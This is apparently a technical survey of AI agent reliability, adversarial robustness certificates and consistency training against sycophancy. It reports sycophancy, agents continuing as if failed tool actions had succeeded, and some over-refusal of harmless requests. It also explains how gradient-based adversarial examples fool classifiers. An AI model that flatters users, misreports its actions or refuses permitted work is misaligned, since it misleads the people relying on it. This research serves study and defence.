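An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a booking system, and acting on the results. An agent given the same task twice, in the same words, may act differently each time, and small differences can grow because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. If an agent has a 99% chance of repeating each step of a previous run, its chance of repeating all of the first 50 steps is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The final result may still be the same, since an agent can reach it by several routes or correct its own mistakes.

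*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the actions in 8,000 runs. The average number of different action sequences per task ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Part of this variation comes from the random choice of tokens, but outputs can still vary at temperature zero, which removes that randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1.

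A company's server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size. One user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The server would produce the same outputs if it received the same set of requests again, but no user controls what the others send.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal probabilities, and the rest of the text then builds on that choice. Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000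 responses were identical. This slows the model down. In a test on a smaller model, it increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Such a difference may be harmless in a chatbot's answer, but an agent may use the changed words in a search query, which brings back different pages and leads to different later steps. Tools also add variation, for example when a website changes between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated, deterministic tools to isolate the variation that comes from the model.

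### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The most detailed measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They found four concerns common to how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, and turned these into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
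| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it fails? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm results? | Compliance, harm severity |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

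Outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{mean of } (2\hat p_t - 1)^2 \text{ for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a share of 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails every time has a share of 0 and scores (−1)² = 1.0, the same as one that always succeeds. The metric therefore rewards repetition whether or not the agent is any good. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, the least accurate of the 15 agents completes only 17% of tasks but has higher outcome consistency than ten of the others.

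Outcome consistency still adds information to accuracy. Suppose two agents are each 80% accurate. One always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks and scores 1.0 for consistency. The other has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task and scores 0.36. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks not to give it.

Repeating the same actions doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 61 cases in which a model acted consistently on hard questions. The scoring program marked 52 of them wrong, and about 70% of those 52 were actually wrong.

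With only five runs per task, the scores are slightly too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly. Scores in an early preprint of the study were too low, because an error in its formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes. The figures below use the corrected formula.

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded and original instructions:

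$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded instructions}}{\text{accuracy on original instructions}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. As with other averages, successes gained can hide successes lost.

The Brier score measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches what happened:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \text{mean of } (c_i - y_i)^2 \text{ over all tasks}$$

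Here *c*ᵢ is the agent's confidence that it completed task *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure.

The score combines two abilities. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so an agent should succeed at 70% of the tasks where it states 70% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.79, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures.

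### Tests on 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, such as changing a flight booking under an airline's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

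Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider offers that setting. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further runs, a program injected tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, or changed data formats, such as 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in Princeton's tracker.

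| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resources used | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

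Gains in reliability look small partly because of the scale. Between the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability, accuracy rises from 17% to 75% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability starts high because even an agent that usually fails gets credit for failing consistently, which leaves it less room to rise. The gap to a perfect score shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

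The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 on outcome consistency. A score of 0.85 over five runs means that on 16% to 23% of tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

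Agents lost little accuracy when tools failed, but several lost much more when the instructions were reworded, a weakness that Brittlebench also found in single answers. The losses were larger on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further off course with each step, whereas an airline's booking tools allow only a few valid actions.

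However, the test of tool failures may have been too easy. The program selected 20% of tool calls for a fault but, according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent would see an error only if all three retries failed, which would happen in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with 20 calls, an agent would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing an error. High scores are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools.

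Some of the rewordings were also easier than the originals. In one GAIA-style example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewording names Paris directly.

### Knowing when an agent fails

Calibration clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the agent's most confident runs was no better than keeping a random selection.

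The agents' stated confidence adds little over a fixed estimate. The three most accurate agents in the tracker succeed at 79% to 80% of tasks and have Brier scores of 0.80 or 0.81, where higher is better. An agent with the same success rate that always stated 80% confidence would score about 0.83 or 0.84.

"Predictability" in this study means knowing when the agent will fail, not what it will do. An agent could get a perfect score by stating 100% confidence after every success and 0% after every failure, even if nobody could foresee whether a failure would mean a missing refund or a cancelled flight. Because the agent gives its rating only after finishing the task, a user can use the rating to decide which results to check, but the agent may already have cancelled the flight.

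Consistency of actions is closer to predictability in the ordinary sense, because someone who has watched one run of a consistent agent has a good idea of what it will do in the next. But it concerns repeated runs on the same input, while Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility is about predicting what happens when the input changes.

### Few tasks and one scaffold for each

Two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and 26 customer-service tasks are very few. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why more runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. If ρ is an agent's chance of success at a given task, the variance of its measured average success rate is

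$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{E[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where *M* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of runs per task, and τ² the variance of ρ from task to task. More runs shrink only the second term. Take an agent with an average success rate of 80%, a τ² of 0.12 and an average ρ(1 − ρ) of 0.04. With 26 tasks, increasing the runs per task from 5 to 100 lowers the standard error only from 7.0 to 6.8 percentage points.

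Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds the results back to it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the scaffold makes a large difference on 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a scientific result from the original paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 completed 95% of the tasks with one scaffold and 51% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 82% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Someone who had learned which tasks it fails with one scaffold would therefore often be wrong about the other.

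### Newer agents

Nadgir and colleagues applied some of the same metrics to five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32%, whereas agents on τ-bench were badly overconfident. The five models' confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands had no relation to the final result. No agent's confidence distinguished successes from failures better than chance.

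*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models, using 507 business tasks such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked whether the company's records ended up correct. The usual measure, pass@1, is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass^20 is the share of tasks on which all 20 attempts succeed. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average success rate on the tasks that an agent failed at least once.

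| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Success rate on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single attempt, but by 30 points when the agent must succeed 20 times in a row. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success at every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row at only about 0.03% of tasks. Instead, its successes are concentrated in tasks it can do every time. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once at 89% of tasks, so at 78% of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Not all of this variation comes from the agents, because a language model plays the customer and may reply differently in each run.

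Tool errors accounted for an average of 80% of failures across models in these tests, including 96% for Opus 5 and 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents failed to recover when a tool reported an error, a lookup found nothing or a request didn't meet the tool's conditions, and some carried on as if the action had worked. This seems to contradict the high scores for handling tool faults in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. The kind of error may explain the difference. An agent can handle a timeout by retrying, but if a booking system rejects a request because a step is missing, the agent has to work out which step.

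### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users, because one may fail the same tasks on every run and the other may fail at random. Separate measures of reliability may become redundant as agents improve, since a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

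The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. For an agent with average accuracy *a*, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The Brier score of an agent that always states its average success rate also rises with accuracy, from 0.84 at 80% to 0.99 at 99%. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were more consistent, but at success rates around 93%, much of that consistency follows from the formula. Very little does at the business agents' success rates, and the difference between Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 at those rates supports the reply.

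In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before the pattern of their failures stopped mattering. An agent that was right 99% of the time and failed unpredictably would get 100 refunds wrong a day if it processed 10,000. They acknowledge that agents would become fully reliable in about three years if the trend in their early results continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

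## Can stability under input changes be proved?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it "gibbon" after each number in the image is moved up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Nobody can see the change. Tests with altered inputs, such as Brittlebench's rewordings, can find failures but can't show that none remain. For small numerical changes, researchers can sometimes prove that there are none.

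### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear model. An attacker moves every input value by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

where *n* is the number of input values and *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, changing one value moves the score by only 0.00007, but changing all of them moves it by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03, so testing a model with random noise rarely reveals the problem.

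For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction to move each input value to increase the error. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits this way, and one network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also attacked a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. An intelligible model can therefore be very fragile. Anyone can read the linear model's weights, and an attacker can use them to find exactly which change does the most damage.

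Researchers still disagree about why the attack works, and the linear explanation may not hold for neural networks. That explanation assumes that a network behaves like a linear model near an ordinary image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the network's response is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

### What attacks leave untested

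One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. It cut the digit network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that figure is for one kind of attack, and another might do more damage. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that surviving an attack shows only that that particular attack failed, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Nobody can test every possible change to an image because there are far too many.

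An attack can miss counterexamples that exist, as results from an annual competition show. The competing programs, called verifiers, try either to prove a property of a neural network or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of 60 problems whose designers hid counterexamples from a standard attack. The overall winner found counterexamples to 45 of the 60. SuperSimple, a basic verifier that searches for counterexamples with that attack, found none.

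### Passing a range through a neuron

A certificate is a proof that an output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Formal verification produces certificates by calculating with whole ranges of inputs. Take a single neuron with two inputs:

$$h = \max(0,\; 2a - b)$$

With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the output 2*a* − *b* is 0.9. Suppose each input can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. The output is lowest when *a* is as small as possible and *b* is as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. It is highest at 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2. If any output above 0.5 means "approve", the lowest output proves that the decision is the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range. If the inputs can vary by 0.2, the lowest output is 0.3, and the inputs that produce it (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5) are a counterexample.

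With more than one neuron, this method can fail to prove a true statement. Suppose a second neuron outputs *a*, and the network subtracts it from the first neuron's output. With inputs that vary by 0.1, the first neuron ranges from 0.6 to 1.2 and the second from 0.5 to 0.7, so the method calculates that the difference ranges from −0.1 to 0.7. But a difference of −0.1 would require *a* to be 0.5 in one neuron and 0.7 in the other. The actual difference is *a* − *b*, which is never below 0.1. Splitting the range of *a* into four equal parts and recalculating for each gives lower limits of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which proves that the difference is always positive.

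The best verifiers combine this kind of splitting with formulas for how each neuron depends on the inputs. Large networks can need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

### What verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

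| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

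The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are tiny, but more than a third of their problems went unsolved. This matters for language models, most of which are transformers too. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Its result is hard to assess because the designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could have passed.

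Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a certificate may fail for an input very close to the point where the label changes.

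A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and with a certificate for a given distance. One team in the competition trained networks to be provably robust and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When each pixel value could change by up to 2/255 of its full range, the best network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. For changes of up to 8/255, the best figures were 35.5% and 57.2%.

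Some images may lack certificates because of the verifier's limits, not because the network is unstable on them. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3% at 2/255, but α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove stability for another 14.3% of the images within 1,000 seconds each.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing does not analyse the network's internals, so it works with networks of any size. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it, not to the original network.

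Cohen and colleagues prove that the most common label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*_B is the probability that it gets the second most common label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1.

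Suppose σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The proof works because moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. With two labels, the worst possible network has a flat boundary between labels, perpendicular to the direction of movement. For that network, label A's share after a move of size *d* is Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5), which falls to 61% at a distance of 0.5 and 50% at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

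A program can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample, often of 10,000 copies. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the program can conclude only that *p*_A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that the standard method took about 14 seconds to certify each image on one graphics card.

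Results have improved considerably on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent figures. It uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification, and trains the classifier on images where the noise removal goes badly wrong. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of Cohen and colleagues.

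| Radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for every input within a stated mathematical distance of the original, but not that the label is right. If a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the label "gibbon" could still be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such errors, but calculating it requires the correct labels, which researchers have for test images but a user may not have for a new photograph.

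A certificate guarantees that no input change within its radius will change the label, which no set of attribution scores can do for an ordinary neural network. However, it does not identify what caused the label, and would be the same whether the classifier had recognised the panda's face or the bamboo behind it.

The mathematical distance also matches human judgement poorly. Brightening a whole 224-by-224 image by one step out of 255 is invisible, but it moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.5. A certificate with a radius of 1.0 therefore doesn't cover this change, or the change to the panda, which was about as large. It does cover changing one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. Some changes inside the radius may even alter the correct answer, as they did with the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited.

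### Certificates for text

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so researchers must choose another way to measure the size of a change. One option is to count edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of character insertions, deletions and replacements. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to word substitutions by making 1,000 copies of each text with some words swapped for similar ones. Its tests included ChatGPT-3.5, which is very old by late-2026 standards.

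Another smoothing method, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses in its text experiments, deletes tokens at random. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion, and 95% of the shortened copies of a review get the label "positive". If an attacker inserts *r* tokens, random deletion removes all of them in a fraction 0.9^*r* of the copies, and those copies look like shortened copies of the original. At least 0.95 × 0.9^*r* of the votes therefore remain positive. This lower bound is 50.5% for six insertions, which is still a majority, but 45% for seven. The drawback is that the classifier has to judge a twenty-token review from about two tokens.

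This guarantee would be based on the number of edits, so it couldn't separate changes that should affect the label from those that shouldn't. It would cover a typo or a filler word, but also the addition of "not". For the review "the film was good", a certificate against one inserted word guarantees that "the film was not good" gets the same label.

Another approach is to prove that a classifier's label stays the same throughout a region of the numbers that represent a sentence. In safeNLP, one of the competition's problem sets, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the points representing them. Verifiers had to prove that every point in the box gets the same label.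 The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. We can learn little about actual sentences from these results, because a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes beyond classifiers and checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token when the numbers representing its prompt change slightly. It certified 40% of 50 samples at a distance of 0.002, which is far too small to turn one word into another. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but not all of those certificates were sound. The factor was set at 2 because tests then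 found no false certificates. None of these methods certifies a current language model's full written answers against free rewording of the prompt.

### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

Some researchers hoped that robust training would also make networks easier to understand. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that robust networks learn features that match human perception better. The evidence was largely visual, from pictures in which each pixel is coloured by its gradient. An ordinary network's picture looks like static, while a robust network's tends to show the outline of the object. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of this work, warns that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on such pictures.

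*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) quantified the effect. One test removes the pixels that the gradient ranks highest, retrains the network, and records how far accuracy falls. A large fall means that those pixels were important. Another test keeps only those pixels. Across the networks, more informative gradients generally came with lower accuracy.

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse by training networks to have interpretable gradients. The networks became more robust, but the training also made their gradients smaller, which would make a network harder to fool even if the gradients were not interpretable.

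These studies support a link between robustness and gradients that highlight sensible pixels. Such gradients fall short of intelligibility in Weld and Bansal's sense, because someone who sees the outline of a panda in the gradient still may not know which edit would change the label.

Randomized smoothing is more firmly connected to prediction because it limits how fast the output can change, and Bilodeau and colleagues' method of testing a range of changes requires a known limit of this kind. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is a label's share of the votes, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. If σ = 0.5 and a label has 90% of the votes, its share must stay between about 81% and 95% for any input change of up to 0.2. A user can therefore predict the range of the vote share as well as the label.

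### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one feature indicates the right label 95% of the time, and 10,000 others each lean towards the right label by only 0.03 standard deviations. A classifier that adds up the weak features is 99.9% accurate. But an attacker can reverse their leans by shifting each one by 0.06 standard deviations, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by these shifts, but its accuracy can't exceed 95%.

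Stability and accuracy don't always conflict. Adversarial training reduced the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. Randomized smoothing, though, reduces accuracy substantially, and more so as the noise increases. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an existing classifier that Sun and colleagues tested without further training. A radius of 0 means ordinary accuracy.

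| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |

More noise allows certificates for larger changes but hides more of the image. Sun and colleagues therefore add a second network that chooses the noise level for each image, and they certify its choice as well. On ImageNet, their system's certified accuracy falls between those of a fixed low and a fixed high noise level. It reaches 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0, compared with 64.4% and 0% for the low level and 47.8% and 24.0% for the high one.

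## Can a model be trained to ignore what should not matter?

None of these certificates covers a user who adds "I think the answer is B" to a question. Developers can instead try consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same with and without a cue that should not matter, using the model's own answer to the plain question as the target. Hase and Potts trained models to admit that a cue had swayed them, whereas consistency training aims to stop the cue from swaying them at all. If it succeeded, anyone could predict that the cue would have no effect.

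### Sycophancy as a failure of invariance

Most of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to believe. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. It also cites a study of 17 models, which found that alignment tuning (later training meant to make models behave well) made sycophancy worse, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant.

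A sycophantic answer can look perfectly reasonable by itself. The problem shows only when someone compares it with the answer to the same question without the user's opinion. *Position* therefore treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If *f* is the model, *x* a question and *g*(*x*) the same question with an opinion added, invariance means

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

A training program can score each pair of responses 0 if they agree and −1 if they don't, and add the average score to the ordinary training objective. The ordinary objective is still needed because a model that always gave the same response would otherwise get a perfect score.

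### Matching the model's own answers

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), introduced by James Chua and colleagues, trains a model on the text of its own responses. The developer gives the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and records its response. She then adds a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trains the model to give the same response to the longer prompt.

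Nobody has to write the target responses, and they are always as good as the current model can produce. But if the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, BCT teaches it to give that wrong answer consistently. *Position* also cites experiments by David Africa and Arathi Mani in which consistency training made deliberately sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested whether matching the model's internal computation would work better. They began with activation patching in the small model Gemma 2 2B, replacing the activations for the whole cued prompt, at every layer, with those for the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching and 65% when they patched only one layer.

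Patching needs a clean version of every prompt, which nobody supplies in ordinary use. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model to produce the clean activations when it reads the cued prompt. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{cued}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where *h* is the list of activations at token *t* and layer *l*, θ stands for the model's current parameters, and θ₀ for its parameters before training, which stay fixed. If the clean activations at some token were (1, 2) and the cued ones (3, 1), that token would contribute (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5.

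The average covers every layer, but only the tokens in the ending that both prompts share, because matching more tokens made training unstable. This shared ending contains the whole question if the cue comes first, but almost no tokens if the cue comes last.

On Gemma 2 2B, ACT raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy to 64%, about 40% of the improvement that patching had achieved.

### Results on five models

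Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, on questions from three existing benchmarks. They tested the models on MMLU questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer and its accuracy on unmodified questions.

| Model | Avoided: untrained | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: untrained | BCT | ACT |
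|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models, mostly without reducing accuracy. Gemini was less sycophantic to begin with. BCT reduced how often Gemini chose the suggested wrong answer from 14.0% to 10.8%, but ACT's improvement of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues write that both methods made Gemini less susceptible to irrelevant cues, but their sycophancy results support this only for BCT.

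The results depended heavily on the source of the target responses. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. Consistency training generally made models refuse harmful requests more reliably, though it sometimes made them refuse harmless requests too.

### Matching attention patterns

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) added two versions. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention patterns. MLPCT matches activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately after attention has brought in information from other tokens.

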